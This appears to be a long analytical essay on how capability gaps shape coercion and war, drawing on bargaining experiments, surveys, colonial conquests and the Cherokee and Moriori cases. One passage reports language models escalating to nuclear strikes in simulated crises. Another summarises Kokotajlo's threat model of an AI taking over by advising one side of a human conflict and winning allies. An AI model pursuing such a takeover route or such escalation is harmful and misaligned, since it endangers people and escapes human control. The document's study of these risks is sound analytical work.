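A simple game with invented amounts illustrates such a test. Two players divide $10 in each of two rounds. The declining player has a 70 per cent chance of winning a fight in the first round but only a 20 per cent chance in the second. Fighting costs each player $1.

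1. The rising player proposes a split of the first $10.
2. The declining player accepts or fights. The winner of a fight takes the money from both rounds, and the game ends.
3. If the declining player accepted, power shifts and the rising player proposes a split of the second $10.
4. The declining player accepts or fights again, now over the second $10 only.

The declining player does better by fighting at once, which is worth 0.7 × $20 − $1 = $13. Peace is worth at most about $11, because the rising player will concede almost nothing in the second round.

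A researcher could test the commitment problem by letting the rising player make a binding promise in the first step. Offering all of the first $10 and $4 of the second would then prevent the fight. The researcher could instead test private information by hiding one player's cost of fighting from the other.

Quek found that the inability to commit sharply increased fighting, but private information made no significant difference. The first result supports the argument that a growing gap is dangerous when nobody can enforce promises. This evidence is useful because historians can rarely observe the same two rivals with and without a way to make binding promises.

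The second result is weaker evidence against private information as a cause of war, because a real effect can be too small for an experiment to detect. Also, hidden costs lead to fighting only if someone risks making a low offer, which cautious participants may not do.

### Why power makes promises harder to believe

A threat also depends on a promise. Schelling's example is "One more step and I shoot", which gives someone a reason to stop only if they believe that stopping will save them. In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro argue that scholars have studied the threat at length but mostly neglected this assurance.

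In their theory, a stronger state's threat is easier to believe because the state is more likely to win a war. For the same reason, it could more easily make another demand after the target complies, so its assurance is harder to believe. The theory doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

Sechser had argued that weak states resist to look tough and discourage later demands. Cebul and colleagues think the explanation can be simpler. A target that expects more demands whatever it does gains nothing by giving in, so it may as well defend what it has. In the 1990s, the Iraqi minister Tariq Aziz complained to United Nations weapons inspectors that Iraq had no guarantee against another attack, whether or not it complied.

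A strong state can partly make up for this with a reputation for restraint, which it earns by keeping its agreements and not demanding more from states that comply. Cebul and colleagues give the example of Otto von Bismarck, who annexed no Austrian territory after defeating Austria and then used treaties to convince other powers that Germany wanted no further changes. His restraint had limits, since Germany took Alsace-Lorraine from France in 1871. Such a reputation is easy to damage. Muammar Gaddafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme, but the United States intervened against him in 2011.

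### A survey about China and the United States

In March 2018, Cebul and colleagues tested the theory on a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans. Respondents read about an imaginary 2025 crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise Chinese sovereignty over the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. China's leader promised peaceful relations but threatened "active measures" if the United States refused. Experts in the story took "active measures" to mean provocations against American forces in the East China Sea.

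The researchers randomly varied two details. Some respondents read that the United States had military superiority in the region, and others that China did. They also read that China had agreed in 2020 to divide the Paracel Islands with Vietnam. Some were told that China had since kept to the deal, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for more.

Respondents then answered as if they were policy advisers. They rated how likely China was to act against American forces if the United States refused, and how likely it was to do so even if the United States gave in. They also chose one of four responses, from accepting the demand to rejecting it at all costs. The two middle options were to refuse but ask Japan to concede, either if any conflict arose or only once more than 100 Americans had died.

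| Measure | Effect of Chinese superiority | Effect of China having kept its deal |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in China's threat (five-point scale) | +0.40 | About zero |
| Belief in China's assurance (five-point scale) | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist (four-point scale) | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Chinese superiority thus made the threat more believable and the assurance less believable, as the theory predicts. The effect on the threat was about twice as large as the effect on the assurance, and respondents became less willing to resist overall. In this scenario, more power made coercion more effective despite reducing trust.

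Cebul and colleagues found that a good Chinese record with Vietnam reduced resistance at least as much as China's military superiority did, without making China's threat less believable. They found no sign that the effect of a good record depended on how strong China was.

The effects are modest. Which side was superior explains under 1 per cent of the variation in how far respondents believed China's assurance. Political leaders might also respond differently from the public. The researchers expect leaders to think further ahead and so, if anything, to worry more about later demands. The results were similar among the respondents who most resembled typical policymakers.

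### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

Each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The side that escalated further gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game.

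State A had the better nuclear arsenal and State B the larger army. At the start, State A had 57 per cent of the two sides' nuclear power and 39 per cent of their conventional power. The story around these forces differed across the seven scenarios. In one, State A was a rising challenger and State B a declining leader, and another reversed these roles. In a third, State A was told that it was weaker in conventional forces and had to rely on nuclear deterrence. Four scenarios had deadlines.

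In every game about rising and declining powers, Payne found models reasoning about acting before an opportunity passed, and he counts this as strong support for power transition theory. But the models' explanations show that their instructions included the words "this opportunity may not come again". Repeating that instruction is weak evidence that the models worked out the danger for themselves.

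Models that were losing often escalated, and none chose any of the eight options for making concessions. The mildest action they took was to return their forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up about 7 per cent of all choices. In one game between two copies of Claude, the copy playing State A was 3.95 points behind and close to defeat. It reasoned that it couldn't win with conventional forces, threatened the other side's cities two turns later and won.

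GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of eight with one. In a contest over minerals, it was behind on the last turn and won after choosing a limited nuclear strike because "the alternative is certain strategic defeat".

Threats worked poorly in the simulation, as they often have for strong states historically. After a nuclear threat, display or attack, the opponent de-escalated only about a quarter of the time.

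The rules explain some of this behaviour. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and territory decided the winner. The models earned no points for keeping their people alive, whereas a real government that gave up a border province would still have its cities. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95 per cent of the games, but no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

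The results also depended heavily on which model was playing. In the same alliance-test scenario, two copies of GPT-5.2 went 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, while Claude and Gemini threatened each other's cities within 16 turns. If relative power determined the outcome, changing the model should have made much less difference. Payne recognises that researchers can learn about human crises from such simulations only if they first establish where the models reason as people do.

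Another test of nuclear decisions gave very different results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, written scenarios with a fixed list of responses. When asked how far to escalate, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2 per cent of their answers. The difference is partly because a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game but only one when answering a single question. The models were also inconsistent. When asked the same escalation question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases.

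Jensen and colleagues also varied which country the models advised. The models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. The gap might reflect real differences in nuclear policy, or just what people have written about the two countries. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with the models', so their results describe how models respond to questions about governments.

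### How extreme were the gaps?

Quek's participants bargained for money under rules that the stronger player couldn't change. They could lose money by refusing a bad offer, but not a home or a country, so they risked little by refusing out of pride. In the ultimatum game, where one player proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing, many people reject small shares. People facing an army might give in more quickly, or they might fight harder because they have more to defend. A laboratory game can show that removing binding promises leads to more fighting, but not how often a nearly helpless group would fight.

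Even at its weakest in the survey, the United States had nuclear weapons and was outmatched only in one distant region, in a dispute over islands it didn't own. Respondents faced no consequences for choosing to resist "at all costs". Their average belief in China's threat was only slightly above the middle of the scale even when China was superior, so greater power could still have made the threat more convincing.

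At an extreme gap, the target may already be sure that the stronger side can carry out its threat. As Cebul and colleagues point out, more power could then mainly weaken the assurance and make the target more willing to resist. But a target with almost no chance in a war might give in even if it didn't believe the assurance, because resisting would save so little. We can't tell from the survey which would happen.

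Payne's two states were close to parity overall, and the nuclear balance was only 57 to 43. Payne concludes that nuclear superiority was useless to GPT-5.2 when its opponents expected it to hold back. We can infer little from this result about an opponent that could attack without fear of retaliation.

None of the three designs therefore tested an extreme gap. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested one with nine language models. Each advised a fictional country, Alpha, competing with another, Beta, for a resource. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and a launch would destroy Beta and win the game immediately, with no possibility of retaliation. Touchent scripted the first nine rounds, and the models made only one decision, in the final round. The table shows how often five of the models launched when the instructions were in English, with 30 runs for each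 figure.

| Model | Alpha losing, 10% to 55% | Level, 30% each | Alpha far ahead, 55% to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% | 93% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 33% | 7% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 53% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Alpha's military advantage was the same in every column. Opus, Sonnet and Gemini Pro launched most often when Alpha held little of the resource, which resembles Powell's argument that the danger is greatest when the side with most of the power has few possessions. But GPT-5.2 and two other models launched every time, even when Alpha was already winning.

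The instructions didn't mention civilians and said that Alpha's leaders expected to win. When Touchent gave Sonnet the same instructions in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate with Alpha far ahead fell from 40 per cent to zero. A result that depends this much on the language can't be a general law about how strong countries treat weak ones. Beta also couldn't surrender or offer a deal, so the experiment tested only the stronger side's restraint, not whether such a wide gap would have led the two sides to settle.

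## Colonial conquest from 1500 to 1900

Between 1500 and 1900, Europeans and their descendants overseas fought, threatened and traded with societies on every inhabited continent. Many of these societies were far weaker, had no outside power to protect them and are missing from most statistics on war. Their history is therefore some of the best evidence on what happens when one group is far more capable than another, though several of the gaps were smaller than they look in hindsight.

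### Three small expeditions

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three conquests from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo, who writes about AI and is not a historian, took most of the details from Wikipedia, but the outline of events is well established.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in the spring of 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 of them lived in its capital, Tenochtitlan, on an island in a lake. On his way inland, Cortés fought some local peoples and allied with others who resented Aztec rule. The emperor, Moctezuma, let Cortés into the capital. Cortés then took him hostage and governed through him for several months.

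In 1520 a second Spanish force, twice the size of Cortés's, arrived to arrest him for mounting an illegal expedition. He defeated it in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. Meanwhile the men he had left in Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, massacred nobles at a festival, and the city rose against them. The Spaniards fought their way out that summer with heavy losses and took refuge in Tlaxcala, an enemy of the Aztecs. Smallpox then spread through the region. When Cortés besieged Tenochtitlan in May 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, so Spaniards made up at most about 1 per cent of his army. The city fell in August.

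Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. An epidemic, probably of smallpox, had killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had fought a civil war over the succession. The winner, Atahualpa, agreed to meet Pizarro, who ambushed his attendants and captured him. Pizarro gave orders through him, killed him the next year, and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of local factions. In 1536 the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, rebelled. He wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The Spaniards did not conquer the last Inca refuge until 1572.

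Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, set out in 1506 to seize the ports that controlled trade in the Indian Ocean. He usually had about a thousand European soldiers. He took Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. He had help from local allies, but he did not benefit from plague or civil war, and some of his enemies had more cannons than he did. His attack on Aden failed in 1513 and he never closed the Red Sea to his rivals, so Kokotajlo overstates his success in writing that he had completed his plan by that year.

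### What Kokotajlo concludes about AI

Kokotajlo was arguing against a simple model of AI takeover. In this model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with almost no money or equipment, so it could take over only if it became stronger than the rest of the world combined. The conquistadors never came close to that kind of strength. Cortés landed with about a thousandth as many troops as Tenochtitlan had.

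Technology helped the conquistadors, but Kokotajlo thinks their lead was too small to explain their victories. In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a talk from June 2020, he says that their guns took about two minutes to reload and that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and gone home. He thinks the rest of the explanation is the conquistadors' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which they had gained from earlier conquests. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, while the Incas had no comparable experience.

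On this view, a takeover is largely "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory attracts allies, who make the next victory easier. An AI might similarly advise one side in a human conflict and end up as the real ruler of both. It might need only better software, such as software for drones, military intelligence and propaganda. Several AIs might compete with each other throughout the takeover, as the conquistadors did.

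Kokotajlo says the cases prove nothing about AI. They do weaken the argument that something cannot be dangerous if it starts small. But the conquests depended on victims who were divided and badly misjudged the newcomers, and an AI would also start on computers that other people own and can inspect.

### Disease, allies and the choice of cases

Matthew Barnett and other readers objected that Kokotajlo had neglected disease. Old World diseases eventually killed most Indigenous Americans, who had no immunity to them. In Peru, an epidemic also set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. In tropical Africa, where local diseases killed Europeans instead, Europeans conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

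Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", then dropped that limit after reading three long histories. Disease had not helped Albuquerque. In Mexico, smallpox arrived after Cortés had captured the emperor and found allies, and it killed those allies too. Even if disease had reduced Aztec strength by 90%, Cortés's original force would still have been outnumbered about a hundred to one.

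This last reply assumes that a society's strength falls in proportion to its population, but an epidemic that kills a ruler, his heir and his commanders can weaken the society by much more than that. The reply is most convincing for Cortés's first year in Mexico. It is less convincing for the siege of Tenochtitlan, since smallpox had killed Moctezuma's successor a few months earlier, and less convincing still for Peru.

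If nearly all of Cortés's soldiers were from the region, the war was largely between Mexican peoples, and the two sides may have been fairly equal. Kokotajlo agrees that these local allies mattered a great deal, and thinks such takeovers work through them. But the Tlaxcalans wanted to defeat an old enemy, not to hand Mexico to Spain. The Spaniards later broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region, though Tlaxcala kept some privileges.

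Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels and won instead, and he has only a partial answer. Ships may be part of the explanation, because the Spaniards could lose an expedition and send another, while nobody in Mexico or Peru could cross the ocean to attack Spain. The capability gap was probably larger than Kokotajlo's description suggests, both for this reason and because horses and steel weapons had no local equivalent.

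The choice of cases may also exaggerate the conquistadors' success. Kokotajlo replies that three such conquests from one small corner of Europe in one generation can't be a coincidence. He also says he had predicted a third case before he found Albuquerque. But he was looking for a success, and many expeditions failed. In the talk, he estimates that perhaps six to twelve wandered around the Americas, found little and died of hunger or other causes. Pánfilo de Narváez, who led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived.

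Kokotajlo points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas, so the Spaniards did not fail against any comparable empire. They did fail against less centralised peoples. According to Princeton University Press's summary of *Power over Peoples*, by the historian Daniel Headrick, the weapons and methods that won Mexico and Peru were ineffective in Chile and Africa. The Mapuche of southern Chile stayed independent for about three centuries. They had no emperor the Spaniards could capture and rule through. A small force may therefore find it easier to take over an organised empire than a loose collection of communities, even though the empire looks much stronger.

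### Asia and Africa before 1800

Outside the Americas, Europeans seldom conquered large states before the late eighteenth century. Sharman argues in *Gunboat Diplomacy* that until then Europeans had no significant general military superiority on land over Asian or African opponents. The Ottoman, Mughal, Ming and Qing empires were far larger than any European kingdom. Japan sent more than 100,000 troops to Korea in the 1590s, and no European power could send that many abroad until the nineteenth century.

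Europeans had an advantage on the open sea. Their cannons could pierce an enemy ship's hull at the waterline, while most Asian naval guns were smaller and meant to kill crews. European hulls, built for the rough North Atlantic, could also withstand fire from these smaller guns. Better rigging let European ships sail closer to the wind, so their captains could often choose when to fight. Europeans lost much of this advantage close to shore and in rivers, where they were sometimes defeated.

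The Portuguese used their ships to make merchants in the Indian Ocean buy passes, a practice that the historian Pearson, quoted by Sharman, calls "precisely a protection racket". They plundered, captured or sank ships without passes, but they had too few vessels to enforce the rule everywhere.

The great land empires mostly tolerated European naval power. The Mughals found it cheaper to bribe Europeans than to build a navy. One ruler in Gujarat said that wars at sea were "merchants' affairs", and a ruler in Sri Lanka declared that the Christians would be lords of the sea and he would be lord of the land. Europeans were much stronger at sea and the empires were much stronger on land, so there was no single capability gap between them. This division, along with each side's limited interest in taking over the other's domain, made accommodation possible.

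On land, Europeans often had to ask permission. Sharman's 2019 book *Empires of the Weak* describes their expansion as "as much a story of European deference and subordination as one of domination". His *Myths of military revolution* attributes expansion before the Industrial Revolution to local support and especially to deference to strong non-Western states. The Asian Review of Books notes in its review of *Empires of the Weak* that Portugal and the Habsburgs put huge numbers of men and large sums of money into North Africa and gained little. The Omanis took the Portuguese fortress at Mombasa in 1698.

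Small places within reach of European ships fared much worse. The Dutch East India Company wanted a monopoly on nutmeg, which then grew only in the Banda Islands. In 1621 it killed, enslaved or drove out most of the islands' people. Its governor, Jan Pieterszoon Coen, had told the directors in 1614 that "we cannot carry on trade without war nor war without trade". The Bandanese could not move inland and had no powerful state to defend them. The company also did not need their cooperation, because it could replace them with slaves.

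Sharman's argument fits the conquest of India less well. The British East India Company won control of Bengal after the Battle of Plassey in 1757, before Europe had industrialised. It bribed an enemy commander, borrowed from Indian bankers and later used Bengal's taxes to pay Indian soldiers. In *Imperialism and Technology*, the introduction to *Power over Peoples*, Headrick attributes the British success in India to tactics and organisation rather than weapons. These are capabilities too, so the Company may have had a considerable advantage even without better guns.

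### Steamships, quinine and guns

Headrick says that European expansion was reaching its limits by the early nineteenth century, as in the British defeat in Afghanistan and the costly French conquest of Algeria. Industry then gave Europeans new means of conquest. According to one estimate he cites, the share of the world's land under European control rose from 35 per cent in 1800 to 84.4 per cent in 1914. The later figure is plausible only if it includes independent countries that European settlers had founded, such as the United States.

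Steamboats could go up rivers and into shallow waters that sailing ships could not enter or leave at will. *Imperialism and War Technology*, summarizing Headrick's 1979 article, reports that quinine made it possible to survive in places where malaria had often killed more than half of the Europeans on early expeditions. In the 1830s, British soldiers still carried muskets much like those of 1704. By the end of the century they had the Maxim machine gun and rapid-firing rifles accurate at long range.

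Steam gave Britain a clear advantage in the First Opium War (1839–1842). British merchants sold Indian opium in China, whose government had banned it. When Chinese officials enforced the ban, Britain went to war to open the Chinese market. The steam-powered iron gunboat *Nemesis* could fight in shallow water and tow sailing ships upriver. In 1842 the fleet went up the Yangtze, cut the Grand Canal, which carried grain to Beijing, and threatened Nanjing. The Chinese government then agreed to terms.

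Historians usually put British deaths in battle at 69, though disease killed many more. Estimates of the Chinese killed and wounded reach about 20,000. China opened five ports, gave up Hong Kong island and paid 21 million silver dollars. It kept its government and nearly all its land, because Britain wanted to trade with China, not govern it. Britain soon became dissatisfied with the settlement, and in a second war, which began in 1856, Britain and France obtained more ports and other concessions.

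The gap in firepower was even greater at Omdurman, in Sudan, on 2 September 1898. The Mahdist state, founded by an Islamic movement, had ruled most of Sudan since the 1880s. Its leader, the Khalifa Abdallahi, had perhaps 50,000 men. According to British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman*, General Kitchener had 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese troops with 44 artillery pieces and 20 Maxims. Ten steamers on the Nile carried another 36 guns and 24 Maxims.

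The Mahdists attacked across open ground. EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman* reports that even Egyptian soldiers with obsolete rifles stopped them at 500 yards, far beyond the effective range of the best-armed Mahdists. About 10,000 Mahdists died, more than 200 for each soldier killed in Kitchener's army, which had 48 dead and 434 wounded. The Mahdist state collapsed, and Britain and Egypt took over Sudan.

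A gap this wide did not deter the Mahdists. They had destroyed an Egyptian army under a British commander in 1883 and captured Khartoum in 1885, so they had reason to think they could win. They also had more recent evidence that they could lose, because Kitchener had defeated another of their armies at Atbara, with the help of artillery, five months before Omdurman. But surrender would not have saved their state, which Kitchener had come to destroy.

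### Isandlwana and Adwa

Better weapons did not guarantee victory in every battle. In December 1878 Sir Bartle Frere, the British high commissioner in southern Africa, demanded that the Zulu king, Cetshwayo, disband his army within 30 days. Frere wanted to remove the kingdom as an obstacle and designed the demand to be refused, like some of the threats in Haun's study. British troops invaded in January 1879.

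The British commander, Lord Chelmsford, divided his force and left one part in a poorly defended camp at Isandlwana. On 22 January about 20,000 Zulus, armed mostly with spears and some old guns, attacked roughly 1,800 British, colonial and African troops who had modern rifles and two field guns. The Zulus killed more than 1,300 of these troops, and at least 1,000 Zulus also died.

Britain responded by sending more troops. In July it defeated the Zulus at Ulundi, and it then exiled Cetshwayo and split his kingdom among 13 chiefs. Britain's larger reserves mattered more in the end than the fighting at Isandlwana, because the Zulus could not stop it from replacing the force they had destroyed there and could not easily replace their own dead.

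Ethiopia won a more lasting victory. In 1889 its emperor, Menelik II, signed a treaty with Italy. The Italian version made Ethiopia a dependency of Italy, while the Amharic version, as CCCOnline's *The Counter-Examples* explains, only opened diplomatic ties. Menelik rejected the Italian interpretation, and Italy invaded in 1895.

By then Menelik had spent years buying modern weapons. European governments tried to keep Africans from getting the best guns, and an 1890 agreement restricted sales across much of the continent. But these governments were also rivals. French traders sold rifles to Menelik, Russia supported him, and Italy had armed him when it hoped to use him against the previous emperor. He paid partly in ivory, gold and coffee, much of it from peoples he had conquered to the south.

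At Adwa on 1 March 1896, about 17,000 Italian and Eritrean troops faced an Ethiopian army of around 100,000, most of whom had firearms. About 6,000 on the Italian side died, and the Ethiopians captured perhaps 3,000 more. Between 4,000 and 7,000 Ethiopians probably died. The Italian government fell, and Italy recognised Ethiopian independence that October, though it kept Eritrea.

Ethiopia could not make such weapons in large numbers, so it was still far behind Italy in industry. It had narrowed the gap enough for its larger army to matter. Menelik also needed a state that could gather and feed 100,000 soldiers, and an enemy that would give up after one disaster. Buying weapons would have done less for a smaller people or against a more determined opponent. (Japan, which built its own modern industry, is a different case.)

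The same rifles widened the gap between Ethiopia and the weaker peoples Menelik conquered. Macmillan's *Ways of the World with Sources*, a history textbook, says that he practically doubled the size of his country by expanding to the south and east. Ethiopia itself remained secure until 1935, when Mussolini invaded with aircraft and poison gas that it could not match. Italy occupied the country until 1941.

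### The Cherokee treaties, 1791 to 1838

The Cherokee of the American southeast faced a capability gap that grew for decades, and the commitment problem that such a gap creates. In the 1791 Treaty of Holston, they gave up some territory, and the United States agreed to "solemnly guarantee to the Cherokee nation, all their lands not hereby ceded". The United States had reason to want peace, since it had fewer than four million people, a tiny army and European rivals nearby. That November, an alliance of Native peoples farther north killed more than 600 of its soldiers in a single battle.

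In a treaty of 1798, the Cherokee ceded another piece of their land and the federal government guaranteed them the rest "for ever". In 1802 it also promised Georgia that it would buy out Native land claims within the state as soon as it could do so peaceably and on reasonable terms. It could keep both promises only if the Cherokee agreed to leave. By 1819 they had given up most of their territory through a series of treaties.

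The Cherokee also lost their possible protectors. Britain stopped supporting Native resistance after the War of 1812, and Spain agreed in 1819 to give up Florida. By 1830 the United States had almost 13 million people, nearly 800 for every Cherokee in the east.

Compliance didn't protect the Cherokee. In 1814 several hundred fought alongside Andrew Jackson against a hostile group of Creeks. They adopted a written constitution in 1827, and many owned farms and some owned slaves, as their white neighbours did. Georgia still extended its laws over their land, where settlers had found gold. In 1830 Jackson, by then president, signed the Indian Removal Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by 102 votes to 97.

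The Cherokee went to court, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in *Worcester v. Georgia* that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land, but neither Georgia nor Jackson acted to protect the Cherokee. In December 1835, a small faction without authority from the Cherokee government signed a treaty that exchanged the eastern lands for $5 million and territory in what is now Oklahoma. Most Cherokee opposed the treaty, but the Senate approved it with one vote more than the required two-thirds.

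In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers and militiamen began forcing the remaining Cherokee, some 16,000 people, off their land and into camps, and then west. There was no war, but a common estimate is that 4,000 Cherokee, about a quarter, died in the camps, on the journey or soon afterwards.

The close votes suggest that the capability gap did not make removal inevitable. Many Americans opposed it, and a few more votes in Congress might have delayed or prevented it. But the Cherokee had little influence over those votes. They also had little other leverage, because settlers wanted their land and did not need their labour.

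Fighting might not have saved the Cherokee. The Seminole of Florida fought removal from 1835 to 1842, and about 1,500 American soldiers died in the war, most of them from disease. The United States still killed or removed most of the Seminole, though a few hundred stayed. Some Cherokee also remained, in the mountains of North Carolina. In the treaty of 1835, the United States promised the Cherokee in the west that no state would ever include their new land without their consent, but Oklahoma included it when it became a state in 1907.

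### Comparing the cases

| Case | Gap | Local allies of the stronger side | Disease | Main demand | Fighting | What the weaker side kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 1519–21 | Horses, steel and ships, but very few Spaniards | Tens of thousands | Smallpox killed Aztecs and Spanish allies | Submission and tribute | War | Some local nobles kept their positions |
| Peru, 1532–72 | Horses and steel, but very few Spaniards | Inca factions and subject peoples | Epidemic before the invasion | Treasure, then rule | War and rebellions | A refuge until 1572 |
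| Indian Ocean, 1506–15 | Large at sea, small on land | Some local rulers | Little effect | Ports and control of trade | Attacks on ports | Inland empires kept almost everything |
| China, 1839–42 | Large in ships and guns | Few | Killed many British troops | Open ports and payment | War | Its government and nearly all its land |
| Zulu kingdom, 1879 | Large in weapons and reserves | African troops | Little effect | Disband the army | War | Much of its land at first, but no independence |
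| Ethiopia, 1895–96 | Large in industry, small in rifles | Eritrean troops | Little effect in battle | Dependency on Italy | War | Independence until 1936 |
| Sudan, 1896–98 | Extreme in firepower | Egyptian and Sudanese troops | Little effect in battle | Rule over the country | War | No state of its own until 1956 |
| Cherokee, 1791–1838 | Extreme in population and wealth, and growing | A faction signed the last treaty | Killed many during removal | Land | No war over removal | Self-government in the west until about 1900 |

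These cases are famous, so we can't use them to estimate how often a capability gap leads to war, but they do show that an extreme gap doesn't reliably prevent it. Several of the weaker sides fought because they had won before, or because accepting the stronger side's demands would have ended their independence anyway.

How much the weaker side kept depended heavily on what the stronger side wanted. Britain could get what it wanted from China, such as access to ports, through a treaty that left China's government in place. American settlers wanted Cherokee land, which they could not have while the Cherokee stayed there. A wider capability gap would have made both demands easier to enforce, but giving up ports would still have been less harmful than giving up all the land.

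Divisions also mattered in almost every case. The stronger side usually recruited people from the region. The weaker side did best when it could exploit divisions among its enemies, as Menelik did. A population facing a much more capable opponent is in greater danger if some of its members expect to gain from helping that opponent.

### The cost of keeping control

Most European colonies in Asia and Africa became independent within three decades of 1945. Headrick finds it paradoxical that the states with the most advanced technology kept improving it but could no longer dominate people who had much less. Sharman, in a book passage that the Asian Review of Books quotes, calls nineteenth-century empires "essentially prestige projects" that often added little to the power of the European countries that ran them.

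Colonial rule required few officials and soldiers from the colonising country while enough local people cooperated. Around 1900, about 1,000 senior British officials and some 75,000 British soldiers governed nearly 300 million people in India, with the help of Indian soldiers, clerks, princes and police. Colonial rule required much more force when people organised against it. France had about 400,000 troops in Algeria in the late 1950s and still left in 1962. Portugal fought in three African colonies from 1961 to 1974, until its own army overthrew the government in Lisbon.

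The cost of control can't explain all of this, because several other things had changed at the same time. Two world wars had exhausted the colonial powers. Rebels could get automatic rifles, often from the Soviet Union or China, and the United States had little interest in preserving its allies' empires. Ideas about acceptable behaviour had also changed. Sharman cites an estimate that about 40 per cent of governments that defaulted on their debts between 1870 and the First World War faced naval force or the threat of it. Strong states later gave up this practice although they still had the ships for it, and Sharman attributes the change mainly to new norms and the growing influence of international lawyers.

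Decolonisation also helped some peoples much more than others. Indians, Algerians and Sudanese were large majorities in their countries, and colonial rulers needed their cooperation. Where settlers had replaced or outnumbered the original inhabitants, independence usually gave power to the settlers' descendants. Spain lost Mexico in 1821 and Peru soon afterwards, but neither the Aztec nor the Inca state returned. The United States never had to return the Cherokee's eastern lands.

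Even where colonial rule ended, it had often lasted longer than a lifetime. Spain held Mexico for 300 years and took enormous amounts of silver from it. Britain ruled parts of India for almost 200 years. Sudan became independent in 1956, 58 years after the Battle of Omdurman, so few adults who saw the Mahdist state fall lived to see independence.

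## Peoples who lacked or refused weapons and machines

Ethiopia stayed independent in 1896 partly because it had bought modern rifles. Other peoples did without the weapons or machines of their stronger neighbours because they couldn't get them or chose not to use them. Some did well and others nearly died out, so the capability gap alone can't explain what happened to them.

### The Moriori

The Moriori settled the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand, sometime between 1000 and 1400. According to their tradition, an ancestor named Nunuku-whenua stopped a war among them and forbade killing. Men could still fight with wooden staffs, but they had to stop as soon as anyone drew blood. The New Zealand Government's *Moriori Deed of Settlement Historical Claims* describes a ceremony in which a father handed his son the old weapons, explained that they were deadly, and had him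 put them back on the altar. The Moriori seem to have largely kept this law for about 500 years, and for most of that time they had no contact with anyone else.

In late 1835, about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, sailed from Wellington with muskets on a British ship. They had heard that the Chatham Islands were good to settle and that the Moriori who lived there would offer little resistance. Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says that the crowded voyage left them severely weakened and that the Moriori, who didn't know why they had come, nursed them back to health. The newcomers then began to take the land and killed the few people who resisted.

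Early in 1836, about 1,000 Moriori met for three days to decide what to do. The younger men wanted to fight and pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one. Two elders, Torea and Tapata, argued that Nunuku's law was a covenant with the gods that they could not break. The Moriori decided to offer peace and a share of the land. When they went home, the invaders attacked their villages, killed about 300 people, around a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest.

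Fighting might not have saved the Moriori, who had no muskets and no experience of war. They probably had their best chance when the invaders first landed, weak from the voyage, but the Moriori had no reason to attack then. Their law still made things worse in one respect, since the invaders came to the islands partly because they expected an easy conquest.

Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 Moriori were alive in 1862. Most of the dead were not killed outright. In an 1862 petition, the elders put two crosses beside the names of people the invaders had killed and eaten, and one beside those who had died of despair or other causes. The NZ Herald gives the totals as 226 killed and 1,366 dead of "despair", which add up to slightly more than 1,561. Killings account for about one in seven of the recorded deaths using the petition's figure, or about one in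 five using the figure of 300 in Māori accounts.

Many of the others died of European diseases to which the Moriori had no immunity. Nobody can now say how many, because hunger and forced labour would have made any infection more dangerous. But sealers and whalers had been bringing diseases since the early 1800s, and the population had fallen only from 2,000 or more to about 1,700 by 1835. *Introduction* (Solomon, 2019), an account by a Moriori descendant, gives the 1835 figure. By 1848 fewer than 300 Moriori were left. The timing suggests that slavery had a lot to do with the collapse, though new epidemics may also have arrived then. The captors also forbade the Moriori to marry or have children, which kept the population from recovering.

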